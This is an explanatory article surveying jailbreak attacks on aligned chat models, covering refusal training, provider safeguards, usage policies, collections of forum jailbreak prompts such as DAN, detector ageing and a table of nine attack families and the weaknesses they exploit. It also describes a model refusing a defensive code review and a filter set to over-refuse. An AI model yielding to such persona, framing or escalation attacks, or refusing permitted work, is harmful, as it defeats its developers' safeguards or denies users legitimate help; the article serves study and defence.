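# Jailbreak attacks that draw harmful content from aligned chat models

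## What a jailbreak is and how chat models learn to refuse

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer most questions, but their developers also train them to refuse some requests, including requests for weapon-making instructions or calls to violence. An aligned chat model is a language model trained first to follow instructions and then to refuse some of them. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets such a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse.

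In a harmless example from June 2026, researchers at Amazon tested Claude Fable 5, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, on computer code with security flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read their report, describes the test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The model refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to repair it, and a repair shows where the flaw was. The US government learned of the report and put the model under export controls on June 12. Anthropic then withdrew it from all customers until July 1, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Moussouris calls the episode ordinary compliance with a defensive request, while Anthropic classes it as a minor jailbreak. Understanding their disagreement requires knowing how a model learns to refuse requests.

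The word "jailbreak" is older than chatbots. It may go back to Unix systems, where administrators confined a program to a "jail", a closed-off part of the file system, and others wrote tools for breaking out. It became common with the iPhone, whose owners jailbroke it to install software that Apple did not allow. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, users were sharing prompts that told it to play a character without rules. The best known character was "Do Anything Now", or DAN. According to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, developers have since taught their systems to stop DAN, though role play can still work in combination with other techniques. Role play is one attack family, a group of jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness; disguised wording is another. Jailbreaking a phone changes its software, but a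 jailbreak prompt leaves the model unchanged, so the model may well refuse the same request, asked plainly, in the next conversation.

### From predicting text to declining requests

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For any run of tokens it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probability of an answer y, made up of n tokens, to a prompt x is therefore a product:

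P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on the prompt and on the part of the answer already written. The model generates a refusal token by token, like any other answer, and the opening words strongly influence the rest. Unless the provider adds a separate check, no step before generation decides whether the model will answer.

Developers shape these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, or weights, which number in the billions. In pretraining, they adjust the parameters on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, to make the token that actually comes next more probable. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes that models acquire harmful capabilities and tendencies this way along with useful ones. Text collected on that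 scale includes extremist writing and accounts of crimes, and a model cannot predict such text well without picking up some of its content. The resulting model, called a base model, has not been trained to refuse requests. It only continues text, so it may follow a question about poisons with an answer, more questions or a passage of detective fiction.

The next stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a much smaller and better set of conversations in which an assistant responds as the developer would like, sometimes by refusing. People, or another AI model working from written rules, then compare alternative answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. The developer trains a reward model to predict these judgments, then uses reinforcement learning to make the chat model more likely to give answers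 that the reward model scores highly. If the graders prefer a refusal over a set of bomb-making instructions, the chat model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests.

The training examples are finite, so the model has to generalise from them to wordings it has never seen. It may answer a request it should decline, or decline a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. The later training also does not reliably erase what the model learned in pretraining. NIST describes this training as curbing undesirable outputs, and notes that attackers can try to recover the underlying capabilities.

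Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can also be trained to consider safety rules in that reasoning. OpenAI did this for its o1 and o3 models with a method called deliberative alignment. The developer attaches the relevant safety rules to a request and has a reasoning model think them through before answering. A judge, meaning a person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful compliance, then screens out the unsafe examples. In this method the judge is a second reasoning model. The developer trains the chat model on the remaining reasoning and answers, paired with the original requests without the rules, so that it learns to bring up the rules unprompted. In OpenAI's version the model learned from its own reasoning, whereas *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses a stronger model to teach a weaker one, and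 found that larger teachers supplied safer examples.

Models trained to reason about the rules still depended on a prompt's wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two prompts that asked for the same hazardous technical information. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the one whose phrasing hinted at harm. They argue that refusal training teaches a model to sort prompts by the user's apparent intent, when the danger lies in what the answer contains. Users with legitimate and harmful aims may send the same prompt.

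Their remedy, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, scores the answer instead. Each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, r = h × s. Suppose a detailed dangerous answer has h = 0.9 and s = 0. Its reward is 0. A bare refusal with s = 1 and h = 0.1 gets a reward of only 0.1. A refusal that gives its reasons and offers a safe alternative might have s = 1 and h = 0.5, for a reward of 0.5, so training favours answers of this kind. For requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, the model learns to give general information and leave out the operational detail.

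The OpenAI team tested this on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. The new models gave fewer unsafe answers than refusal-trained ones on dual-use prompts, and about the same number on openly malicious prompts. GPT-5 and o3 differ in much besides their safety training, so comparing them alone would give only weak evidence about its effect, but a second pair of models that differed only in safety training showed a similar pattern.

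*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in the field from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives, though its own method changes only how the model declines, not which requests it declines. This trend complicates jailbreak research because, when the developer intends a partial answer, a judge can no longer sort responses into refused and answered and has to decide how much detail is too much.

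### Safeguards around the model

Everything so far happens inside the model, but a company that runs its model as a service can also put protections around it. These protections and refusal training together make up the company's safeguards. The most important addition is the filter, a separate and usually smaller model that checks prompts or answers and can block them. Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring as further layers for Fable 5. Access controls set what a user can do according to who the user is. At one stage, Anthropic had Fable 5 hand over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, while the company worked on access for trusted biologists. For monitoring, which happens after the fact, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study successful attacks and shut them down. The company admits in its *Statement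 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that keeping this data has a real downside with customers. Providers can also ban accounts.

Developers can deliberately set a filter to over-refuse. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter blocks some requests that are probably innocent, so that an attacker who gets slightly past it still obtains only harmless content. Anthropic calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that users would find it frustrating. The company does not expect its layers of safeguards to stop all misuse even in combination, and GAO also says that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse.

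### Compliance, injection and retraining

If someone asks a harmful question in ordinary words and the model answers, no jailbreak has taken place. The developer may never have trained the model to refuse that question, or the training may have failed. This distinction affects how to read the usual measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of forbidden requests, or of attempts, that a judge counts as answered. If a model answers 20 of 100 forbidden requests when a tester asks them plainly, and 30 when the tester uses an attack, the attack success rate is 30 per cent, but the attack raised the share answered by only ten percentage points.

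Fable 5 falls close to this line. Moussouris argues that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that no developer can remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing code. Anthropic's own published categories partly support her. Anthropic classes repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, though its filter still blocks much of the latter as part of the safety margin. In one instance, however, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic does mean to block the automatic writing of exploits. "Jailbreak" seems a fair word, because the model did in effect answer a request it had refused, which was to find the flaws. But the answer was of little value, since every other model Anthropic tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic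 then trained a filter that stops the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts routine coding more often, which is roughly the drawback Moussouris had predicted.

The answer lacked uplift, the improvement in how well people do at a task with the model compared with other sources, such as a search engine. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity gives the lowest grade to any jailbreak that provides no uplift. The company's example is Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have rated as serious, but one that does so today gains the attacker nothing, because every scanner detects it. The grade also depends on breadth. A universal jailbreak is one attack that works on a wide range of forbidden requests to the same model. Anthropic reported at the end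 of June 2026 that nobody had found one for Fable 5 after thousands of hours of red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses in the interest of its owner or the public. There is no agreed standard yet for judging jailbreaks, so people can disagree about what counts as one. Shortly after the launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real one.

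Prompt injection and jailbreaking are different attacks, although people often use the names interchangeably. Willison (2024), a software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection", objected to this. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks the safety measures built into the model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted instructions to untrusted text. Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through one channel. In the indirect form, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read on someone else's behalf, so the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The two can overlap, and NIST recognises that a user may inject a jailbreak to override the system prompt, which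 contains the developer's standing instructions.

Someone with access to the parameters can also retrain a model until it no longer refuses. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention and lists it separately from jailbreaking, but Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, count attacks on a model's training as jailbreaks too, and distinguish those that change the parameters from those that change only the input. The narrower usage is more helpful for asking why trained refusals fail, because a retrained model may have no refusal left to get past. For attacks through the input, Mao and colleagues formally define the attacker's goal as finding the prompt x that makes a chosen output y as probable as possible, with the model held fixed. This is a little too strict, because an attacker rarely needs one exact text and will accept any answer that serves the purpose.

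### Closed and open-weight models

What an attacker can change depends on how the developer released the model. Attackers can reach a closed model only through its provider's service. They write the prompts, and can sometimes adjust settings such as the randomness of token selection or see the token probabilities. Some providers offer fine-tuning, which lets customers change the model's parameters in limited ways. Without fine-tuning, an attacker has to get past both the refusal training and the filters, using an account that the provider can monitor and close.

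Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. They can then inspect every calculation inside it, try prompts without limit or supervision, leave out the filters, and retrain the model if prompting fails. Refusal training is the only safeguard included in the download, and the user can undo it. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer when the export order arrived in June 2026, but a developer that has published its model's parameters cannot recall the copies or add a filter to them later.

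## The kinds of content models are meant to refuse

Each developer decides, within the law, which requests its model should refuse. The closest thing to a public record of those decisions is the usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with a model. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models catalogued the policies of ten leading developers. All ten published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them (*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, 2024).

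Usage policies set rules for users, however, and they do not cover exactly the same requests that models are trained to refuse. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit political campaigning and academic dishonesty, but it is often unclear from a request for a speech or an essay how the user will use it. For *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote and collected 160 forbidden questions based on five providers' policies. When asked these questions without a jailbreak attack, eight models answered on average 86 per cent of those about political activities and 3 per cent of those about illegal activities. The first figure is probably high because the models were not trained to refuse those requests.

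Developers also write rules for the model itself. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, describes a content safety policy that defines the disallowed categories, when the model should refuse and which partial answers are acceptable. Usage policies are a good guide to the subjects at stake but a less precise guide to what a model will actually decline.

### Five policies and four test lists

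The table compares the policies of five companies with four lists that testers use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed, while Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, now publishes its rules as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* accompanies an open-weight model. Customers who use Meta's models through its paid interface accept a separate policy, as a copy of the terms kept by ConductAtlas shows.

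The test list in *JailbreakRadar* has 16 categories with ten questions each. HarmBench (2024) has 320 requests, and AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories. The newest list is the Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy, which the testing company Artificial Analysis developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft. Artificial Analysis presents it in *Toward a safer future* (2026), along with a Safety Index that tests part of it.

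| List | Weapons, explosives and drugs | Incitement and violence | Other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All weapons; illicit goods | Terrorism, violence, threats | Self-harm, harassment, fraud, hacking, child sexual abuse; hate only as hate-based violence |
| Anthropic | Weapons, explosives and precursors; illegal drug production | Inciting or promoting extremism, terrorism or any act of violence | Hateful behaviour, self-harm, harassment, fraud, malware, child sexual abuse, all sexually explicit content |
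| Google | Instructions for making or obtaining illegal or regulated substances and goods; weapons not named | Extremism, terrorism, violence and its incitement | Hate speech, self-harm, harassment, fraud, malware, child sexual abuse, pornography |
| SpaceXSI | Biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons; guns and drugs not named | Promoting critical harm to human life, including pro-terrorist activity | Fraud, hacking, stalking, sexualising children; no item on hate speech |
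| Meta (Llama 4) | Guns, illegal weapons, illegal drugs; biological and chemical weapons through US statutes | Violence, terrorism, content intended to incite violence | Self-harm, harassment, discrimination, fraud, malicious code, child exploitation; no item on hate speech |
| Chu and colleagues | No category of their own | Terrorist Content, Physical Harm | Hate, malicious software, privacy, disinformation, adult content and others; child endangerment left out |
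| HarmBench | Chemical and biological weapons and drugs | No category of its own | Cybercrime, harassment, misinformation, copyright |
| AILuminate | Indiscriminate weapons | Violent crimes | Hate, self-harm, child sexual exploitation, privacy, defamation and others |
| Artificial Analysis | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Not among the examples listed | Tested now: offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety. Planned: deception, bias, privacy and others |

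The companies agree on prohibiting instructions for making the worst weapons but differ over how much else to name. Anthropic prohibits work on these weapons, their precursors and their delivery mechanisms, as well as any attempt to make a biological agent more lethal or harder to treat. SpaceXSI covers guns, explosives and drugs only through its general requirement that users obey the law. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* covered military uses and guns but cited only US arms-export rules. Meta added the US statutes on biological and chemical weapons for Llama 4.

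Incitement includes calls to attack, extremist propaganda and threats, and policies usually group attack planning with them. The policies' wording is more open to interpretation here. Meta prohibits content "intended to incite or promote violence", but a model can only guess at intent from a prompt. The phrase "critically harming human life" in SpaceXSI's policy plainly covers a call to murder, but perhaps not a call to beat someone up.

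The remaining content has little in common except that developers consider it immoral or unlawful. All five prohibit the sexual exploitation of children, fraud and some form of hacking or malicious code. They differ on hate speech. A racist tract that names no victim and calls for no violence clearly breaks the rules of Anthropic and Google, but it breaks the other three policies only if a reader stretches an item on harassment, discrimination or illegal content. Anthropic and Google also prohibit erotic fiction about adults, while OpenAI names only sexual violence, non-consensual material and content involving minors. The same story could therefore count as a successful jailbreak of one model and an ordinary answer from another.

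### Harm by information and harm by the text itself

Instructions for building a weapon are harmful only if they are correct and hard to find elsewhere. Instructions with a wrong step may fail or injure only the person who tries them, and correct instructions that are available in any library add little risk. A call to attack a minority can do harm if it reaches an audience, even if everything in it is false, and the falsehoods may make it more effective.

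What an attack success rate means depends on the kind of harmful content requested. Suppose a tester gets 100 answers to requests for weapon instructions, and a judge marks all of them as harmful compliance. If 40 of them would work, and 30 of those 40 are easy to find elsewhere, only ten give an attacker anything new, and it takes a specialist to identify them. If the 100 answers are instead leaflets calling for violence, a careful reader with no special training can confirm on sight that most of them are harmful. The attack success rate is 100 per cent in both cases, but for the weapon instructions it is little evidence of danger until someone has established whether such instructions work in practice.

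This doesn't make incitement the graver problem, since one working set of instructions for a biological weapon could lead to far more deaths than any leaflet. A leaflet also hurts no one if it stays on its author's computer. The internet already holds plenty of propaganda, so a model may contribute by producing more of it, translating it and tailoring it to readers. Finding out how much this adds also takes evidence, but checking the text for errors isn't enough, because the evidence has to show how the text affects audiences.

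The usual policy categories mix content that does harm by giving someone working instructions or tools with content that does harm through its effect on a reader. Most policies list attack planning beside incitement, but an attack plan, like a recipe, is likely to fail if its facts are wrong. Malicious code has to run. Threats and racial abuse do harm when someone reads them, and a fraudulent email only has to be believed. Self-harm content can do harm in either way, so Anthropic prohibits both glamorising suicide and asking for methods. Developers forbid the creation of sexual material about children whether or not anyone else ever sees it.

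HarmBench gives a rough idea of the mix of requests in a typical test set. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts HarmBench's 320 requests by the style of answer they call for. Step-by-step instructions account for 66 requests, techniques for 39 and code for 31. These 136 requests (42.5 per cent) mostly ask for something that has to work. Another 78 call for persuasive text and 26 for offensive text, and these 104 (32.5 per cent) mostly do harm by being read. The remaining 80 concern copyright and fit neither description. A single success rate for HarmBench is an average over all these kinds of request.

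### Where the lines are in dispute

Most arguments about refusals concern material that resembles forbidden content but serves another purpose. A historian, for example, may want a wartime propaganda speech explained line by line. Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Anthropic's wording has a similar effect, since explaining a speech does not "incite, facilitate, or promote" anything. Both approaches depend on the user's purpose, and the only evidence of that purpose is what the user says.

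A fictional frame matters less for instructions than for incitement. Readers can follow a working synthesis recited by a character in a novel as well as one in a manual, and the story seldom suffers if the author keeps it vague. But a demagogue's speech has to be persuasive to succeed as fiction, and anyone can copy it and post it as their own. There is no neat solution, and developers allow fiction in some cases but not others. Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction from its ban on impersonation, but forbids sexualising minors even in fiction or role play. Google's rules prohibit "the insulting of others", which would rule out much political satire if Google did not allow exceptions for art.

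In chemistry teaching, the dispute is over how much detail a model should give. Students need to know why some compounds explode, and they can find this in textbooks. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to leave out only the operational detail, which is one way to serve these students. Meta was stricter with Muse Spark, whose safeguards refuse "dangerous or dual-use topics of concern" in chemistry and biology. Meta found that its deployed system refused 98 per cent of one set of biology requests, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 59.2 per cent. Some of that gap may come from a difference in Google's policy rather than from a less reliable model.

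People who work against extremism sometimes need text that models are meant to refuse to write. A content moderator, for example, might want sample propaganda in a movement's own idiom to train a program that detects it. Anthropic exempts content moderation from its rules on surveillance and censorship but has no such exemption in its rules on incitement. Google's scientific exception could cover the request. OpenAI may grant particular partners exceptions case by case, sometimes under written terms. Anthropic names two verification programmes, for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and may also agree special terms with governments. Verifying who someone is gives more assurance than accepting a stated purpose, but it favours institutions over students and small charities with equally good reasons to ask.

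Laws on harmful content also differ between countries. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and mostly protected speech in the United States, but a developer that publishes an open-weight model releases it with the same refusals in both. SpaceXSI defers to "the applicable law in the relevant jurisdiction", which a model may be unable to identify. Anthropic applies its own rule worldwide in at least one case, treating everyone under 18 as a child regardless of local law. Chu and colleagues sorted their categories by hand into general ones, which rest on common moral principles, and specific ones, which may depend on the region.

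Developers also change what they forbid. In February 2021, OpenAI clarified that customers could not build tools that generate tweets and Instagram posts, which most people today would consider harmless. A forbidden question written for one year's policy may therefore be allowed under the next year's.

### Why some testers keep to the clearest harms

These disputes make testing difficult, because scoring correct refusals requires agreement on which refusals are correct. Artificial Analysis therefore limits the first version of its Safety Index to "near universally condemned harms with no legitimate use", chosen with its industry partners. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where much depends on context. The score gives more weight to refusals but also counts how often a model answers harmless requests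 about the same types of harm, so a model cannot get the top score by refusing everything.

This is a sensible place to start, and it spares the index from grading models on their politics. But "no legitimate use" is too strong for at least one of the chosen harms, since Anthropic explicitly allows security specialists to attack systems with the owners' permission. The narrow choice also makes the index less useful to anyone interested in incitement. The taxonomy's examples don't include calls to violence, hate and harassment, so a model could do very well on the index and still write propaganda on request.

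Chu and colleagues left child endangerment out of their test because it is so strictly forbidden, whereas Artificial Analysis includes child safety. An older test set, AdvBench, contains 24 requests about bombs, so that one topic weighs heavily in the result. Chu and colleagues removed such duplicates and gave each category ten questions, and two people checked that every question broke the relevant rule. But an average over their 16 categories gives failing to disclose the use of AI the same weight as terrorist content.

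Finally, the policies restrict jailbreak testing. All five companies prohibit getting around their safeguards. Meta added this clause to its Llama policy between the third and fourth versions. OpenAI also forbids unsolicited safety testing, and SpaceXSI allows attempts only by its official red team or with written consent. Yang and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models and one closed model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They left out OpenAI's models because they did not have the company's consent and thought it might block their account.

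## Attack prompts collected from users and online forums

ChatGPT's early users posted jailbreak prompts on Reddit, in Discord chat groups and on prompt-sharing websites. Most providers restrict jailbreak testing, but researchers could collect these prompts without attacking anyone's service. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of them. Its dataset contains 15,140 prompts of all kinds, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. The platforms' users had identified 1,405 of the prompts (9 per cent) as jailbreaks. Three people independently sorted a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

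### How shared prompts spread and how long they lasted

Shen and colleagues grouped the 1,405 prompts by how similar their text was. They compared every pair by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and linked the pairs that were similar enough. A clustering algorithm then picked out 131 groups of closely linked prompts. These groups mainly reflect copying. If two people think of the same trick but phrase it differently, their prompts end up in different groups, so the number of groups is not the number of distinct attack methods.

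More than 90 per cent of the groups of related prompts had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts posted the prompts in each of these small groups to two sources over 42 days. For the 11 larger groups, the averages were 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days.

The earliest and most widespread of these groups contains the original "Do Anything Now" (DAN) persona prompt and its close variants. The first copy in the collection appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023. Variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later, and the last one dates from October 11. Prompts in a second large group combined the persona with a claimed special mode and other devices, and averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 in the DAN group. Jailbreak prompts overall were about one and a half times as long as ordinary shared prompts, but Shen and colleagues found no significant link between length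 and success.

New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. From September 2023, however, websites supplied about three quarters of the jailbreak prompts. One Discord group's prompts took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, because members had asked each other not to repost them where providers might notice. Most contributors were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the busiest posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers.

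These dates record how long people kept posting a prompt, not how long it worked. To test whether prompts kept working, Shen and colleagues combined five prompts from each of the 11 large groups with 390 forbidden questions and tried them on three versions of GPT-3.5. The March 2023 version answered 68.5 per cent of the time and the June version 67.1 per cent, but the November version answered only 10.3 per cent. Without a jailbreak prompt, all three versions answered about 41 per cent of the questions, largely because the list included topics such as political lobbying and financial advice.

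By November, adding a well-known jailbreak prompt made the model less likely to answer. The model even refused simple arithmetic when it came with one of these prompts, which suggests that OpenAI had found a way to recognise the prompts themselves. The recognition was shallow, since reworded versions got through more often. Three prompts from the smaller groups still worked more than 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because OpenAI had not come across them. Popular prompts seem to have worked for months and then mostly failed together when the provider updated its model.

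### How detectors age

A detector that recognises known prompts must be updated as new ones appear. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and ran it unchanged on the other nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent.

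Weekly retraining removed most of this decline without any new human labels. Each week the detector classified the new prompts, and the researchers added them to its training data, treating its labels as correct. When each version wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7 per cent of jailbreaks and the unchanged detector caught 95.8 per cent.

The method depends on attacks changing gradually enough for last week's detector to label most of this week's prompts correctly. Piet and colleagues also tested two kinds of attack text that a program finds by trial and error, neither of which was in the training data. Of the prompts that drew harmful answers, the retrained detector caught 10 per cent of one kind and 14 per cent of the other. A slower check caught 51 and 79 per cent. It separates the suspected attack from the request, attaches the attack to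 ten other harmful requests and counts how many kinds of harm appear in the answers.

About 3,000 of the attacks in Piet and colleagues' data are simulated, although they describe the data as real user interactions. The simulated attacks use 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten prompts at random, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes, and attached a harmful request to each. The change they measured therefore partly reflects changes in votes. The results are good evidence that a fixed detector gets worse, but the 5.5 per cent figure is not an estimate for any real service.

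The other 900 or so attacks come mainly from the collection that Shen and colleagues started. Piet and colleagues kept only about a third of the 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks. They discarded 1,036 role-play scenarios from the website FlowGPT, which were mostly long stories meant to draw out sexually explicit text and could not be used for any other request. They also discarded harmless prompts, notes on how to use a jailbreak, and harmful requests with no attack attached, among others. This is largely consistent with the near-perfect agreement among Shen and colleagues' labellers, who judged only whether a prompt was a jailbreak, while Piet and colleagues wanted attacks that people could reuse for any request.

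### What chat logs add

Chat logs include prompts that people typed but did not think worth sharing on a forum. Jailbreaks are rare in these logs. Piet and colleagues found 54 among about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations, but they looked only at prompts that drew a harmful answer from their test model, so they missed failed attempts.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and two other universities, draws on two chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The researchers took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and kept the 16,854 prompts that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. After reading about 200 of these prompts, they defined 35 tactics and had GPT-4 search the whole set for those tactics and new ones. GPT-4 listed 105,438 uses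 of a tactic, about six per prompt, and a program sorted them into 5,688 clusters. Some of the tactics, such as wrapping a request in humour, were missing from earlier lists.

The 5,688 clusters are groups of similar tactics, each of which is part of a jailbreak prompt, sometimes only its tone, rather than a complete method. The number of clusters also depends on how similar two descriptions must be before the program merges them. The researchers report that the logs are richer in tactics than forum prompts, which yielded 510 clusters. But they drew on only 666 forum prompts, and the sample of logs was 25 times as large, so it would contain more variety anyway. Their finding that users combine several tactics in one prompt is sounder, and it means that any scheme with one label per prompt loses information.

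In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) pooled 2.2 million conversations from six datasets to test whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary chats. They compared features such as length, vocabulary and readability in a sample of about 104,000 conversations. Almost all the differences were negligible, and the largest was that jailbreaks were slightly longer. They conclude that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks become.

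Creo and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak is too weak to support this claim. They count a conversation as a jailbreak if software scores both the user's and the model's text as toxic. That includes an exchange of insults but probably excludes a polite request for weapon instructions disguised as a chemistry exercise. The count is most likely to miss the most sophisticated attacks. They also found that replies became less toxic in June 2023 and stayed that way, which they attribute to model updates. Yet Shen and colleagues' forum prompts worked about as often on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version. The updates may have made everyday replies less toxic without doing much to stop deliberate attacks.

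### Nine attack families

Researchers sort jailbreaks from these collections and from published papers into families. The table groups them by form, meaning what an observer can see in the prompt or conversation. It leaves out the subject of the request because an attacker can use the same attack with many subjects. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) lists hazards and attacks separately for the same reason.

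| Family | Weakness it relies on | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Role play and personas | A model trained to follow instructions will also play a part, even one that rejects the rules | No skill to copy a shared prompt; any account |
| Claimed authority or special modes | The model cannot check who is writing or whether a mode exists | No skill to copy a shared prompt; any account |
| Fictional, academic or hypothetical framing | The model infers the purpose from the prompt, and anyone can state a respectable purpose | Some writing ability; any account |
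| Persuasion | The model learned from human text, in which people often give in to arguments, appeals and pressure | Skill with words, or a second model to write the prompts |
| Disguise by language, encoding or style | Refusal training includes few examples in rare languages, codes or unusual styles | Knowledge of the language or code, or a conversion tool; a target model able to read the result |
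| Splitting a request | Each part looks harmless alone | Planning and some grasp of the subject |
| Gradual escalation over several turns | The model tends to stay consistent with the conversation so far | Patience and an account that stays open |
| Long runs of examples | The model tends to continue a pattern in its prompt | Many prepared examples and a model that accepts long prompts |
| Machine-searched text | Small changes in wording can change whether the model refuses | Expertise and computing power, and for some methods access to a model's parameters |

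Similar families of attack are easy to confuse. A persona changes who is supposed to be answering, while a fictional or academic frame changes the answer's supposed purpose. An attacker who claims to be the model's administrator is claiming authority over it, while one who cites a respected expert is using persuasion. Splitting hides a harmful request by dividing it into parts, which can all appear in one message. Escalation always takes several turns because it starts with a harmless topic and moves towards a harmful one.

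Forum posts and chat logs document some of these attack families better than others. Personas, special modes and fictional frames are plentiful in both. *JailbreaksOverTime* and *WildTeaming at Scale* cover only single-turn attacks, so they cannot include escalation. Piet and colleagues also left out machine-searched text because it is less common, costs more and takes considerable expertise. Most of what is known about escalation and machine-searched text comes from laboratories.

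*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 48 master's students in Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand, usually with more than one technique each. Personas and fictional or academic frames appeared in 51 per cent, persuasion in 18 per cent, disguise in 10 per cent and claimed privileges in 7 per cent. These figures show what students try in two hours on a weak model, and some of their tasks, such as getting it to reveal a secret word, had nothing to do with harmful content. But the students' preference for role play and framing matches that seen in forum prompts.

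The students had no time to run a machine search themselves, so in 51 conversations they used text that other researchers had already found. Reusing such text doesn't take the expertise and computing power needed to find it. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a carefully written persona, so the skill needed to create an attack is a poor guide to how many people can use it once someone has published it.

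Giarrusso and colleagues have a separate family for prompts that give the model conflicting goals, for example by ordering it not to refuse. The table has no such row because these orders regularly appear in DAN and similar prompts, usually as part of a persona or a claimed mode.

### Sorting by form or by the model's weakness

Other surveys classify attacks by the weakness they exploit in the model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes three. Under competing objectives, the model puts helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. Mismatched generalisation occurs when pretraining covered a subject or a form of text that safety training did not. Weak robustness occurs when safety training covered the area but with too few examples, so small changes to a prompt can defeat it. A fourth category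 holds attacks that exploit more than one of these weaknesses.

In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, Zhou, Sun and Meng sort 43 published methods by four weaknesses. Two come from training: gaps in the training data and human habits the model picked up from text. The other two arise while the model generates an answer. Its attention can spread too thinly over a long or cluttered prompt, and it has no built-in step for reconsidering an answer once it has begun. The paper also records practical details, such as whether an attack needs one query or many and what access it requires.

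Grouping attacks by why they succeed helps a developer decide what to fix. If disguised requests succeed because safety training covered too few languages, the developer can add more languages. If they succeed because the model continues an answer it has started, a check during generation might help, but adding languages won't. The grouping can also bring together attacks that look very different, such as a request in a rare language and one in a cipher.

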